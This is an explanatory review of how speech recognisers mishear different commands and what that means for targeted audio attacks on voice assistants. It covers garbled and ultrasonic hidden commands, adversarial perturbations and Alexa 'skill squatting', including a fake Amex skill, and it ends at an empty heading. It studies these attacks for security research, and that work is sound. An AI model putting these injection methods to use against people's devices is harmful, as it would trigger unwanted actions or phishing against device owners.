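# How speech recognition varies from command to command, and what that means for targeted audio attacks

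## From sound to command: the background

In speech recognition, a computer converts spoken audio into text. Phones, smart speakers and cars rely on it for voice commands. A speech recogniser transcribes what a person says, and other software acts on the text. Recognisers handle some commands better than others, because they transcribe some words correctly almost every time and others almost never.

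Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Hidden Voice Commands* that anyone who can make a sound near a device can send it voice input, for example through a loudspeaker at an event or a popular video. In a targeted attack, the attacker makes audio that causes the recogniser to output a chosen phrase, called the target phrase. In an untargeted attack, any wrong transcript counts as a success. Like ordinary recognition, targeted attacks work better for some phrases than for others. The commands a recogniser gets right most reliably may or may not be the ones an attacker can force most easily. This is hard to settle partly because "sensitivity to a command" can mean at least three different things.

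### One command, stage by stage

Carlini and colleagues played three phrases to phones, including "Turn on airplane mode." A device that obeys this command drops its wireless connections, so *DolphinAttack* (2017), a study of inaudible commands, lists it as a way to deny service to the owner. There are five stages between the spoken words and the lost connection.

A voice assistant starts listening for a command after it detects a wake phrase such as "OK Google". *Acoustic Cybersecurity* (2023) reports that on Amazon's Alexa devices, a neural network on the device monitors the microphone for the wake word, and the device records the speech that follows only after a detection. Because every command follows the same wake phrase, this step should not favour "turn on airplane mode" over "call 911". The wake phrase itself may well be easier or harder to inject than any command, because a detector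 built for that one phrase processes it. Some experiments bypass this step. For *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (2023), researchers uploaded part of their attack audio directly to speech-to-text services, and a success there does not show that an assistant would have started recording.

Next the recogniser filters the recording and computes acoustic features, a compact description of which frequencies are strong at each moment. According to the textbook chapter *Automatic Speech Recognition* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), OpenAI's recogniser Whisper takes a 25-millisecond window every 10 milliseconds and reduces each window to 128 numbers, one for the energy in each frequency band on a logarithmic scale. The average word in conversation lasts about 250 milliseconds, so a four-word command fills roughly 100 windows, or 12,800 numbers.

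Those numbers depend on the command's phonemes. A phoneme is a unit of sound that distinguishes words. According to lecture slides from Stanford University, swapping one phoneme for another changes the word or syllable. For example, changing the vowel in "luck" gives "lock". In ARPAbet, a phonetic alphabet for American English, "turn on airplane mode" is written [t er n aa n eh r p l ey n m ow d]. It has fourteen phonemes, compared with twelve for "call 911" and eight for "OK Google".

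Vowels are generally louder and longer than consonants, according to *Phonetics and Speech Feature Extraction* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). A stop such as [t] or [p] is a brief blockage of the air followed by a burst, and a fricative such as [s] is a hiss. Background noise should therefore mask some phonemes before others. A command that differs from similar commands in its vowels may still be recognized in noise that hides the [t] another command depends on. For an attacker who has to produce the sounds, however, the [t] might be easier, since imitating a long, loud vowel could take more added energy than imitating a faint burst.

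A neural network then converts the features into scores for letters or pieces of words. *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications* (Huynh, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2022) describes older designs, which split the work among separately trained models: an acoustic model that converts features to phonemes, a pronunciation model that converts phonemes to words, and a language model that estimates which word comes next. Newer designs train everything jointly. Both kinds assign probabilities to several possible transcriptions. *SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), a systematisation of research on these attacks, gives the example of a recording of "lock" that scores 90% for LOCK, 7% for LOOK and 3% for LOKK. When a command has a close alternative, as "airplane" does in "a plane", a smaller change in the scores can make the system choose the wrong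 one.

At the fourth stage, a decoder turns the scores into text, and the wording of the command starts to matter as well as its sound. In a recogniser like Whisper the decoder is itself a kind of language model. It writes the text piece by piece, and the probability of the whole is a product:

p(y₁, …, yₙ) = p(y₁ | X) × p(y₂ | y₁, X) × … × p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, X)

Here X is the audio and each y is a letter or word piece. Every factor depends on both the audio and the text so far, which raises the probability of word sequences that were common in the training transcripts. After "turn on airplane", the model should need little evidence from the audio to output "mode".

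The size of this help shows in the word error rate, the standard score for recognisers:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and N is the number of words the person said. In a table by Huynh and colleagues, one type of recogniser has a word error rate of 27.3% on the *Wall Street Journal* speech data without linguistic information, and 8.2% with a trigram language model, which predicts each word from the two before it. Sometimes the word patterns a recogniser has learned override the sound altogether. In a passage that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, OpenAI's developers report that Whisper tended to write down plausible but almost always wrong names for speakers, because many of its training transcripts contained speakers' names.

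Most models score shorter sentences higher, because a product of probabilities shrinks with every further factor, so designers usually add a correction. Among single words, though, the short ones fail more often. Goldwater, Jurafsky and Manning (2010), in *Which words are hard to recognize?*, cite earlier studies that found more errors on short words and on infrequent ones. They analysed two recognisers of telephone conversation and added a third group, "doubly confusable pairs", which are words that sound alike and that the language model also rates about equally likely. Those two systems had word error rates of 17.0% and 18.8% and are long out of date, so the exact figures matter little now. But any decoder that combines sound with expectation still has trouble when neither one separates two candidates.

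Finally, software matches the text to an action. Suppose the spoken command is "turn on airplane mode" and the transcript reads "turn on a plane mode". The transcript has one substitution ("plane" for "airplane") and one insertion ("a") against four spoken words, a word error rate of 50%. The attempt fails under exact match, a scoring rule that accepts only the target phrase word for word, but the phone may still switch to airplane mode. When an assistant accepts many wordings, more transcripts lead to the same action, so the command is easier for both the owner and an attacker to trigger. Carlini and colleagues applied a similarly tolerant rule when they scored what human listeners had understood, counting "activate airplane functionality" as "turn on airplane mode".

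In *Nonsense Attacks on Google Assistant*, Bispham, Agrafiotis and Goldsmith (2018) found several nonsensical word sequences that triggered a target command, although people in a listening test could not understand them. This is evidence that some stage between sound and command accepts inexact input, but an experiment that observes only the final action cannot show whether this happens in transcription or in matching the transcript to a command. Attackers could also exploit app names. *LeakyPick* (2020) summarises a proposal to divert commands to a malicious voice-assistant add-on whose name sounds like, or paraphrases, that of the add-on the user wanted.

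This reasoning from how the parts work gives only possible causes: length, phonemes, similar-sounding alternatives, frequency in training text and loose matching. These are hard to separate. For instance, people tend to take longer to say rare words, so a difference between a common command and a rare one may be due to length rather than frequency. Only an experiment that varies one cause and holds the others constant can show which of them is responsible.

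### Decibels and signal-to-noise ratio

Decibels (dB) express the ratio of two powers as ten times its base-10 logarithm. A tenfold ratio is 10 dB, a hundredfold ratio is 20 dB, and a doubling is about 3 dB. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the power of the wanted signal relative to that of the noise, given here in decibels. In one test, Carlini and colleagues measured spoken commands at 88 dB beside the phones and background noise at 73 dB, so the SNR was 15 dB and the speech had about 32 times the power of the noise. When the SNR fell below 5 dB, or about three times the power, the phones no longer identified the sound as speech. The same happened when the loudspeaker was more than 3.5 metres away, and the researchers guessed that the recogniser is designed to discard distant sounds.

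Attack papers often use the same ratio, but the "signal" is the carrier, the speech or music that the attacker alters, and the "noise" is the perturbation, the distortion that the attacker adds. A higher SNR means a quieter attack. If one target phrase works at 20 dB and another only at 10 dB, the second needs a perturbation with ten times the power.

### Ways to inject a command

An attacker's options depend on what they know about the recogniser and how the sound reaches it. A white-box attack uses the recogniser's internal parameters, which anyone can get for an open-source system. In a black-box attack, such as one on Alexa or Siri, the attacker can only submit audio and observe the output. An audio file fed directly into the recogniser arrives intact. When the sound travels over the air, from a loudspeaker through a room to a microphone, echoes, background noise and imperfect equipment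 can destroy a delicate perturbation. Abdullah and colleagues therefore rate attacks that survive this route as much stronger.

The simplest way to inject a command is to play it aloud as ordinary speech. In 2017 a Burger King commercial contained the words "OK, Google. What is the Whopper burger?" and set off Google Home speakers and Android phones in viewers' homes. *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio* (Liu, Kapadia and Williamson, 2023) describes that case and another in which a television anchor's joke led Amazon Echo devices to try to order a $160 dollhouse. The speech was not disguised in either case. The weakness of this method is that an owner within earshot can hear the command and cancel it.

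To keep the owner from noticing a spoken command, an attacker can garble it until people take it for noise while the recogniser still transcribes it. *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues, 2019) reported successes against all 12 models tested, seven of them proprietary. *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (December 2023) repeated two attacks of this kind and found that the recognisers then current resisted them better, and that one form of garbling failed on every model. The survey adds that designers make assistants less sensitive to noisy audio to avoid accidental activation, which also makes these attacks harder.

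Attackers can send voice commands as ultrasound, which is too high for people to hear. Microphones respond slightly non-linearly, which can make them record the ultrasound as a normal voice command. *Inaudible Voice Commands* (Song and Mittal, 2017) used this effect to attack an Android phone and an Amazon Echo from two to three metres away. The conversion happens in the hardware, before any filter in the recogniser can remove the high frequencies. Attackers cannot extend the range simply by raising the power, because, as *Light Commands* (2020) explains, the transmitter has the same non-linearity and begins to leak an audible version of the command.

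In all three cases, a person or a speech synthesiser has usually spoken the command. An attack that adds a perturbation to a carrier can work without the command ever being spoken. The listener hears a song or an unrelated sentence, perhaps with a little noise, and the recogniser outputs "turn on airplane mode". The attacker typically finds the perturbation by making many small adjustments, guided by the same kind of error measure that developers use to train recognisers.

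### Three meanings of sensitivity

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, undistorted utterances of a command that the recogniser transcribes correctly. The recognition threshold is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) at which the recogniser gets a spoken command right half the time. Two commands can both have a clean accuracy of 100% and still differ in threshold, if one starts to fail in light traffic noise and the other is still recognised in a crowded bar. A command that the recogniser gets wrong most of the time even in silence has no threshold.

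Injection cost is the smallest perturbation with which a target phrase reaches a stated success rate, the share of attempts in which the recogniser outputs that phrase under a stated matching rule. For a single attempt with exact match it is

cost(x, y) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which f(x + δ) = y

where x is the carrier, δ the perturbation, ‖δ‖ its size, f the recogniser and y the target phrase. In practice nobody knows this minimum. Attack algorithms find a perturbation that works, seldom provably the smallest, so a published cost is an upper bound and may say as much about the algorithm as about the phrase. The carrier also enters the definition. Abdullah and colleagues suggest that a recording of "lock" may be easier to turn into CLOCK than into OPEN. CLOCK needs one more phoneme at the front, whereas OPEN shares none with the carrier.

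Clean accuracy and recognition threshold concern real utterances of a command. Injection cost concerns how far some other sound has to be changed before the recogniser outputs that command, so a command could rank high on one measure and low on another. A spoken "turn on airplane mode" contains fourteen phonemes in a predictable order, so noise can wipe out several and leave the decoder enough to fill in the rest. A piano piece used as a carrier contains none of them, so the attacker has to supply the evidence for the whole phrase. Length could therefore make a command both more robust to noise and harder to inject. A short word with similar-sounding alternatives might often be misheard when someone says it, yet be easy to inject into a carrier that already contains one of those alternatives.

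Frequency in training text should have the opposite effect. If the decoder gives a phrase a high probability, it needs less acoustic evidence for it, whether that evidence comes from a person's voice or from a perturbation, so the best-recognised commands would also be the easiest to forge. Reasoning alone does not settle which effect is stronger. The answer could also differ between recognisers. In experiments by Abdullah and colleagues, attack audio made for one recogniser almost never worked on another, even when the two were copies trained separately on the same data with the same settings. But that result concerns individual pieces of audio, and the same phrases might still be hard to forge on two recognisers that respond to different perturbations.

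## Which words are misheard: 188 words sent to Alexa, and recognisers since

Clean accuracy is the easiest of the three kinds of sensitivity to measure, because it takes only recordings of people speaking and access to the recogniser's transcripts. In January 2018, researchers at the University of Illinois measured it on Amazon Alexa for 188 English words. Alexa transcribed a few words correctly every time and others never, and it repeatedly made the same mistake on some words. *Skill Squatting Attacks on Amazon Alexa* (Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues, 2018) also showed that an attacker could exploit these repeated mistakes without making any attack audio.

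### 188 words, 60 speakers, 50 tries each

Alexa does not transcribe audio files on request, but it does pass a literal transcript to skills, the third-party apps that run on it. Kumar and colleagues therefore wrote a skill called "Record This" that sent the transcript back to them. The recordings came from the Nationwide Speech Project, a collection led by Ohio State University. Sixty people, five men and five women from each of six dialect regions of the United States, read the same list of single words. Of the 188 words, 76 have one syllable ("mice", "dome") and 112 have more ("alfalfa", "nectarine"). The group reports 11,460 recordings, slightly more than the 11,280 expected from 60 speakers reading 188 words each.

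Alexa did not always return the same transcript for the same file. The group could not see inside the system, so they guessed at several reasons, such as changing load or Amazon testing different versions side by side. They therefore sent every recording 50 times and got 572,319 transcripts, excluding 681 requests that got no answer. Repeating a recording averages out Alexa's variability but adds no new voices, so the score for each word is still based on about 60 recordings.

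Alexa's overall accuracy was 68.9%. It recognised three words (2% of the list) correctly every time, "forecast", "robin" and "tiger", and never recognised another 9%. The ten lowest-ranked words, all at 0%, were "bean", "calm", "coal", "con", "cot", "dock", "heal", "lull", "lung" and "main". All ten have one syllable, while nine of the ten best words have two or more. Length does not fully explain the results, though. Alexa got "good" right 99.9% of the time but never got "unadvised" right, transcribing it in 147 different wrong ways, including "an advised" and "hundred biased".

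Some of the zero scores understate how well Alexa recognised the sound of the word, because a transcript counted as correct only if it had the right spelling. Alexa usually wrote "calm" as "com" and "main" as "Maine". A human typist who heard "main" on its own would also have to guess the spelling. A sentence would normally make it clear, but here the decoder had no other words to go on. The 68.9% is therefore a poor guide to how well Alexa handled whole commands in 2018, although it is a fair measure of how well a single word can be identified from its sound alone.

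### Errors that repeat

For each of the 188 words, one or two transcripts came up more often than the rest. Kumar and colleagues call the most frequent wrong transcript the word's "most common error", and they use its share of all the word's errors to measure how predictable the errors are. Alexa got "boil" wrong every time, and 94.3% of those errors were "boyle". For a typical word there were 15 different wrong transcripts. The group then divided the words at 50% on both scales, error rate and share of the most common error:

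| | One wrong transcript makes up more than half of the errors | No wrong transcript dominates |
|---|---|---|
| **Alexa is usually wrong** | 12.8% of words (24 words, such as "boil") | 9.6% of words (such as "unadvised") |
| **Alexa is usually right** | 21.3% of words | 56.4% of words |

An untargeted attacker can rely on words from either cell in the upper row, but a targeted attacker needs words like "boil", because nobody can predict how Alexa will transcribe "unadvised". The group calls the errors for the 24 words in the upper left cell systematic.

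Eight of the 24 errors are homophones, words with the same pronunciation and different spellings, such as "sail" and "sale". In five of these eight, Alexa wrote a proper noun, such as "Maine" for "main". Two errors are compounds that Alexa split, "super highway" and "out doors", and one is a common misspelling, "preferrably". In these eleven cases Alexa may have identified every sound correctly and still failed the test. The group could not explain three other errors, "mill" heard as "no", "full" as "four" and "earthy" as "Fi", even after listening to the recordings.

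In the other ten, the wrong word differs from the right one by a single phoneme. Seven swap vowels, as in "luck" to "lock", "coal" to "call" and "wet" to "what". Two confuse [t] and [d] ("dime" to "time", "sweeten" to "Sweden"), and "loud" to "louder" adds a sound at the end. Vowels should survive noise better than consonants, but noise probably mattered little here because the recordings were made for speech research. Neighbouring vowels sound alike, and the boundary between them differs from one American accent to another.

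Alexa may also have favoured common words. It replaced "coal" with "call", "wet" with "what", "dime" with "time" and "bean" with "been", and each replacement is more common than the original. These errors resemble the doubly confusable pairs that Goldwater, Jurafsky and Manning found in telephone speech. For Alexa, though, the effect of word frequency is only a guess, because Kumar and colleagues did not compare frequencies, and Alexa also replaced "lung" with the less common "lang".

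### From a wrong word to the wrong app

A user opens a skill by saying its name, as in "Alexa, ask Boil hello." An attacker who knows that Alexa turns "boil" into "boyle" could publish a skill called Boyle to receive requests meant for Boil. Kumar and colleagues named this skill squatting, after typosquatting, in which someone registers a misspelled web address to catch people who mistype the real one. Skill squatting exploits the recogniser's errors, so it can work even when the user says the name correctly.

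To test whether the errors would carry over to unfamiliar voices, the group split the 60 speakers at random into two halves. They found 27 words with systematic errors this time, using only the first 30 speakers. For each word they set up two skills, one with the real name and one with the name that Alexa tended to write. They then requested the real skill using recordings of the other 30 speakers, five times per speaker. The wrong skill opened at least once for 25 of the 27 pairs.

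Opening the wrong skill at least once is an easy threshold to meet with about 150 requests per pair. The wrong skill opened more than half the time for 18 of the pairs. The following table groups the results by the cause of the error, for the pairs whose cause the study gives.

| Cause | Requested skill → skill that opened instead, with success rate |
|---|---|
| Same pronunciation | Sell → Cell 100%; Sail → Sale 95.0%; Calm → Com 67.9%; Outshine → Outshyne 21.2%; Main → Maine 3.1%; Boil → Boyle 0% |
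| One phoneme different | Coal → Call 100%; Lung → Lang 100%; Rip → Rap 88.8%; Luck → Lock 81.9%; Dull → Doll 80.8%; Dime → Time 65.2%; Wet → What 62.1%; Sweeten → Sweden 57.4%; Bean → Been 17.8%; Loud → Louder 0% |
| Split compound | Outdoors → Out Doors 71.0%; Superhighway → Super Highway 19.7% |
| Unexplained | Mill → No 84.6%; Earthy → Fi 53.3%; Full → Four 26.8% |

The cause of an error is apparently little help in predicting whether the attack works. The success rate ranges from 0% to 100% for homophones, and also for pairs that differ in one phoneme. The transcription test does not predict success either. Alexa transcribed spoken "boil" as "boyle" nearly every time, yet it never opened the Boyle skill, and the group found no clear explanation.

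The attack using Loud and Louder failed because "louder" is a built-in command. Alexa misheard "loud" as "louder", as expected, but it raised the volume instead of opening the skill. The step that matches text to an action stopped this attack, but it can also help an attacker. Kumar and colleagues suspect that "coal" became "call" every time because Alexa chooses from fewer candidates when it looks for a skill name than when it transcribes free speech.

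Skill squatting is unusual because it needs no perturbation of the audio. The carrier is a person saying "coal", and the target phrase is "call". But the attacker has little choice of target, because it has to sound close to something the victim was already going to say. The group found 31 skill names in Amazon's store that contained one of their 24 words, including "Test Your Luck", which a skill called "Test Your Lock" could have squatted. They ran all their tests in a developer environment and published nothing in the store, so their success rates apply to the public system only if it behaves the same way.

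The magazine version of the study describes a more worrying pair. Alexa had often transcribed "accelerate" as "Xcelerate", so Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues (2019) tried the name "Am X" against the American Express skill, which users open by saying "Amex". Alexa selected "Am X" in every case. A fake skill with that name could have shown users a copy of the bank's login page.

### Predicting errors for words nobody has tested

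The 188 words cover very few of the names an attacker or a designer might want to check. Kumar and colleagues therefore tried to learn which phonemes Alexa confuses, to predict errors in words they had no recordings of. If Alexa transcribes "luck" as "lock", for example, it might also transcribe "duck" as "dock".

The hard part is deciding which phoneme was misheard. Alexa transcribed "absentee" as "apps and t.", which changes the phonemes from [ae b s ah n t iy] to [ae p s ah n d t iy]. The method first lines up the two strings so that as many phonemes as possible match. The [d] in the output has no counterpart in the input, so the method attributes it to the phoneme just before and records that [n] can become [n d]. The [b] is also unmatched, but it sits between the matched [ae] and [s], so the only reasonable reading is that it became [p]. The method records nothing when the alignment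 leaves several possibilities open, as it does for "consume", which Alexa transcribed as "film" and which shares only the final [m] with it.

The result is a list of phonemes, each with the sounds Alexa has substituted for it. To predict errors for a new word, the method replaces each phoneme in turn with each of its recorded substitutes and keeps the results that are English words. For example, "should" is [sh uh d], and the list includes [ow] as a substitute for [uh], so the method predicts "showed".

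The group tested these predictions on recordings from Forvo, a website where volunteers upload pronunciations. The method made predictions for 12,869 words outside the original list, and Alexa made one of the predicted errors on 3,606 of them. The paper gives this as 28.8%, but the counts come to 28.0%.

This is a decent result from 188 words, though the test was lenient. The group sent each recording 50 times and checked only whether any observed error was among the predictions, so a word Alexa misheard once could count the same as one it misheard every time. Most Forvo words also have a single speaker. Without a comparison against randomly swapped phonemes, it is hard to know how much of the success comes from Alexa's particular confusions and how much from misheard words generally resembling the original. The method can produce a list of names worth testing, but it does not show which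 ones Alexa will confuse often.

The group ran the method on the skill store and found 381 pairs of existing skills with confusable names. Many involved "fact", which Alexa often wrote as "facts" or "fax". One user of Phish Geek, a skill about the rock band Phish, had complained in a review that they got facts about fish, presumably from a skill called Fish Geek. The group found no clear evidence that anyone had chosen such a name on purpose, and suggested that Amazon check new names for confusable sounds before publishing them. They also calculated that someone could in theory squat 16,836 of the store's 23,238 distinct names, or 72.5%. They had no recordings to check this against, and most of the predictions for Forvo words were wrong, so the real share is probably much lower.

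### Region and gender

Alexa correctly recognised 71.9% of women's words and 66.6% of men's, and its accuracy also differed significantly between dialect regions. The systematic errors differed between regions too, which matters more for an attack. Kumar and colleagues found 46 words with a systematic error in at least one region. For 22 of them the error was absent in at least one other region, and for 11 it appeared in only one region. Alexa systematically turned "pull" into "pole" for speakers from four regions, but not for those from the North or the South.

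An attacker could use such words to reach one group of people and mostly spare the rest. In tests with pairs of skills, the success rate in the intended group differed significantly from the overall rate for 8 of 11 regional pairs and 10 of 12 gender pairs. "Fade" opened a skill called Feed for 59.0% of requests by Mid-Atlantic speakers, compared with 14.7% overall. "Rip" opened Rap for 97.9% of requests by women, compared with 66.7% overall. With only ten speakers in each region, two or three unusual voices could shift a regional figure considerably. Still, with differences this large, a single accuracy figure for a command can be badly wrong for some users.

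### What recognisers get wrong in 2025 and 2026

The Alexa figures date from January 2018, and even then Kumar and colleagues thought the system's particular errors were unlikely to carry over to other recognisers. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed current source on ordinary English. It compares eleven dictation systems, including ones from Google, OpenAI and Meta, tested in October and early November 2026. One member of the team read 106 messages aloud, 10,776 words in all, and the team streamed the recordings to each system. In a quiet room and with default settings, word error rates ranged from 6.9% to 13.6%. Some of those errors came from the reader, because repeats and self-corrections that were not in the script counted as errors. The researchers work for a company that makes dictation software, and they have released their English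 recordings and all the transcripts.

Mansoor and colleagues sorted the wrong words by kind. Between 14% and 35% of them, depending on the system, were numbers in the wrong form, such as "seven" where the script had "7". The system had recognised these correctly but written them differently, as Alexa may have done when it wrote "Maine" for "main". Another 14% to 23% were near-misses like "request" for "requests", and only 3% to 5% were names. The rest, roughly half, were other ordinary words.

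Names make up a small share of the errors mainly because the messages contained only 183 name words. At default settings, the systems transcribed between 81.4% and 93.4% of the name words correctly, and between 88.4% and 96.9% of the other words. After a correction for the number of comparisons, the gap was clear for only one system, Deepgram's Nova-3. In the quiet recordings alone, no system was clearly worse on names. But the scripts used names like "Maria" and "Notion", which probably appear many times in recognisers' training data.

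Rare names remain a problem. *Improving Speech Recognition of Named Entities in Classroom Speech with LLM Revision* (Trinh, He and Whitehill, 2025) describes the error rate of leading recognisers on names and special terms in lectures as still high. Having a language model correct the transcripts cut errors on these words by up to 30%. *Advancing STT for Low-Resource Real-World Speech* (2025) reports that the mistakes left in a recogniser for regional broadcasts often involve uncommon names. The errors listed in *REFRAMED* (2026), a study of audio description for films, closely resemble those for Alexa. A spot check of a commercial recogniser's remaining errors found mostly misspelled character names, missing or swapped articles, homophones, and compound words that the scoring program handled badly.

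Recognisers do worst on text that has to be exact down to the symbol. *VoiceCodeBench* (Baumgartner, Tai and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 systems on 300 recordings by 85 speakers, who read out 1,482 items such as prices, web addresses and software commands. Across all systems, 93.7% of numbers, dates, amounts and measurements were transcribed in usable form. The median system managed 52.0% for software commands (range 8.0% to 78.0%) and 46.8% for web addresses. People normally type these commands, and speakers have to pronounce the punctuation ("double dash dry dash run"). A transcript that reads "dry run" without the dashes fails, even though every word is right. The low scores are therefore little evidence of how well recognisers handle "turn on airplane mode". The system with the lowest word error rate, 4.3%, ranked twelfth in recovering the items, so a system's general accuracy is a weak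 guide to its accuracy on particular items.

How someone speaks can also matter more than which word they say. When the reader in the study by Mansoor and colleagues whispered, four of the eleven systems left out 26% to 32% of the words, while the rest left out at most 3%. The same four left out 7% to 31% of whispered words in recordings of 107 other speakers. For one of them, Qwen3-ASR, the researchers traced most of the loss to a speech detector they had added in front of the recogniser. If the detector rejects a command, the command fails whatever its phonemes are. Making the detector less strict reduced the share of words missing from their own whispered recordings from 32.2% to 5.7%.

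### Are short words still the weak ones?

No one seems to have repeated the 188-word test on a current recogniser, so the available evidence is less direct. Mansoor and colleagues do not break down their errors by word length, and their definition of a near-miss excludes wrong words of fewer than four letters, such as "rap" for "rip".

The closest modern equivalent of the test used OpenAI's Whisper and sentences built around easily confused words, with nothing in the rest of the sentence to show which word was meant. In *Covertly improving intelligibility with data-driven adaptations of speech timing* (2026), Whisper got 21.4% of these target words wrong, where the researchers would have expected 5% to 10% on ordinary material. *You Sound a Little Tense* (2025) reports the same 21.4% for synthetic speech and adds that 71% of the errors were swaps between two paired words that differ in one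 sound. The two works probably share much of their test material, so they count as one piece of evidence. The 71% comes from only 72 phrases with one or two target words each, so it is based on about thirty errors at most. Still, these swaps are the same kind of mistake as "coal" for "call", made by a much newer recogniser.

Short utterances also do worse than long ones, at least on older models. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) reports that wav2vec 2.0, a 2020 model, had word error rates of 40.6% to 73.3% on utterances of up to ten words in three collections of emotional speech, and 25.0% to 38.8% on utterances of thirty words or more. *You don't understand me!* (Cumbal, Moell and colleagues, 2024) compared three Swedish recognisers and found that in conversation they often returned nothing for utterances of four words or fewer. Google's did so 174 times, compared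 with 12 times for longer utterances.

Cumbal and colleagues also conclude that recognisers often get monosyllables wrong, such as "ja" (yes), "och" (and), "du" (you) and "jag" (I). This conclusion is weaker because their ranking divides a word's errors by the number of all other words in the data. That number is nearly the same for every word, so very common words rank highest simply because people say them often. When the researchers divided by how often each word occurred, the list changed to longer, rarer words like "komedier" (comedies) and "skillnad" (difference).

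Recognisers are therefore probably still prone to mishear short words spoken alone, but shortness itself is unlikely to be the cause. Most words in any English message are short, and the systems in the 2026 dictation test got around nine in ten or more of the ordinary words right. A short word is at risk when other words sound like it, as with "coal", and there is no context to rule them out. This happens much more often with a skill name or a one-word command such as "stop" than with a full sentence.

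## Garbled and ultrasonic commands: a large difference and a small one

Attackers usually want a device to act on a whole command, not a single word. Two early studies injected whole commands and compared the results for different phrases. In 2016, Carlini and colleagues found that phones recognised one garbled phrase in 95% of trials and another in only 40%. A year later, *DolphinAttack* reported success rates of 100%, 98% and 96% for three commands sent as ultrasound. The difference between phrases was much smaller in the ultrasound test, probably in large part because that test was so easy that almost any command would have passed it.

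In both experiments, the attack audio started as ordinary speech containing the target phrase, so the results show how well a phrase is recognized after distortion, not how hard it is to inject.

### Three phrases in a noisy conference room

Carlini and colleagues garbled recordings with a program that reduced the speech to the kind of acoustic features recognisers use, then rebuilt a sound from those features alone. This removes much of what people rely on to understand speech. The group adjusted four settings by hand, looking for versions that the phones would still recognise but people would not.

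They played the recordings about three metres from a Samsung Galaxy S4 and an iPhone 6, both using Google's recogniser. Ceiling loudspeakers played noise from a casino, a classroom, a shopping mall and an applauding crowd. The table gives the phones' results at an SNR of 15 dB, averaged over the four kinds of noise, and the share of human transcripts that had the right meaning.

| Phrase | Phones, normal | Phones, garbled | People, normal | People, garbled |
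|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 36/40 (90%) | 38/40 (95%) | 356/400 (89%) | 86/376 (22%) |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 30/40 (75%) | 18/40 (45%) | 315/456 (69%) | 109/444 (24%) |
| "Call 911" | 36/40 (90%) | 16/40 (40%) | 283/324 (87%) | 246/260 (94%) |

The listeners were Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who earned a bonus for each correct transcript and could replay the audio as often as they liked. A phone's owner would probably hear an attack only once, so these figures may overstate how often owners would understand it.

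The attack worked very well for "OK Google". Phones recognized the garbled version about as often as the normal one, but the share of people who understood it fell from 89% to 22%. For "call 911" the attack failed in both respects. The phones usually missed the garbled version, and 94% of the human transcripts were right. The researchers had thought this recording was unintelligible, and they suggest two reasons for their mistake. They already knew what the recording said, which made them poor judges of whether others would understand it, so they should have tested several candidates on outside listeners. "Call 911" is also a very familiar phrase to Americans, and all the listeners were American.

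To check their own judgement, the researchers also counted how many listeners got at least half of the phonemes right. For the garbled phrases, 24% of listeners did so for "OK Google", 47% for "turn on airplane mode" and 95% for "call 911". The order is the same, but "turn on airplane mode" looks less well hidden on this measure.

### How much 40 trials can show

With only 40 trials per phrase, some of the differences between the phones' scores could be due to chance. A confidence interval gives a range of true success rates that fit the observed count. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small samples:

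interval = [ p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of trials, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For the garbled "OK Google", p is 0.95 and n is 40. The formula gives (0.998 ± 0.083) / 1.096, or 83.5% to 98.6%. The simpler textbook formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), would put the upper end at 102%, which is impossible.

The interval for the garbled "turn on airplane mode" is 30.7% to 60.2%, and for the garbled "call 911" it is 26.3% to 55.4%. Both are clearly separate from the interval for "OK Google", but they overlap each other almost completely, so the experiment cannot show which phrase is easier to inject. The normal versions cannot be ranked either, because their intervals also overlap. A result of 30 out of 40 gives 59.8% to 85.8%, and 36 out of 40 gives 76.9% to 96.0%.

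The formula assumes that the trials are independent, which these were not. The group played the same recordings to the same two phones in the same room. If one phone handled a recording badly, it would probably do so every time, and repeating the trial would add little information. If the 40 trials gave only as much information as ten independent ones, the interval for "OK Google" would widen to about 66% to 99% and the one for "turn on airplane mode" to about 20% to 73%, so the two would overlap. The results also come from one garbled recording per phrase, so even a narrow interval would apply only to that recording and not to the phrase in general.

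Because the researchers tuned the garbling by hand for each phrase, they may also have garbled "OK Google" less than the others. The listeners' results are some evidence against this, because people understood the garbled "OK Google" about as rarely as the garbled "turn on airplane mode", but the phones recognised "OK Google" about twice as often. The comparison is not conclusive, since some phrases are easier for people to guess than others.

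A larger test in the same study suggests that "OK Google" was the exception. The researchers garbled thousands of ordinary English sentences with the same program and sent them to Google's recogniser without background noise. It transcribed 41.74% of them correctly, close to the 45% and 40% for the other two commands. The test conditions differed, so the match may be partly a coincidence. "OK Google" plausibly did better because it is a wake phrase, and its dedicated detector has an easier task than a recogniser that must choose among all possible sentences.

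### The same phrases at other noise levels

Carlini and colleagues also varied the volume of the noise and plotted the success rate against SNR, from 0 to 40 dB. They drew separate curves for each phrase, phone and kind of noise, with the normal and garbled versions side by side. In general, success rates rise with SNR and are higher for normal speech.

At 15 dB, the phones recognized the two versions of "OK Google" about equally often on average. The garbled version was 30 percentage points behind for "turn on airplane mode" and 50 points behind for "call 911". With little background noise, though, the phones often got the garbled commands right at least 80% of the time. The weaker phrases must therefore have caught up considerably as the room got quieter, and a comparison made only in a quiet room would have found a much smaller difference between the three phrases.

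A few of the curves dip as the SNR rises, even though recognition should get easier. The researchers suspect this is because they calculated the SNR from the median noise level. A burst of applause can cover a word without changing the median much. Uneven noise may also favour short commands, since they can miss a burst that would overlap a longer one. The study gives no recognition thresholds for the phrases. Estimating them would require fitting a curve to the success rates.

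### Short words drop out first

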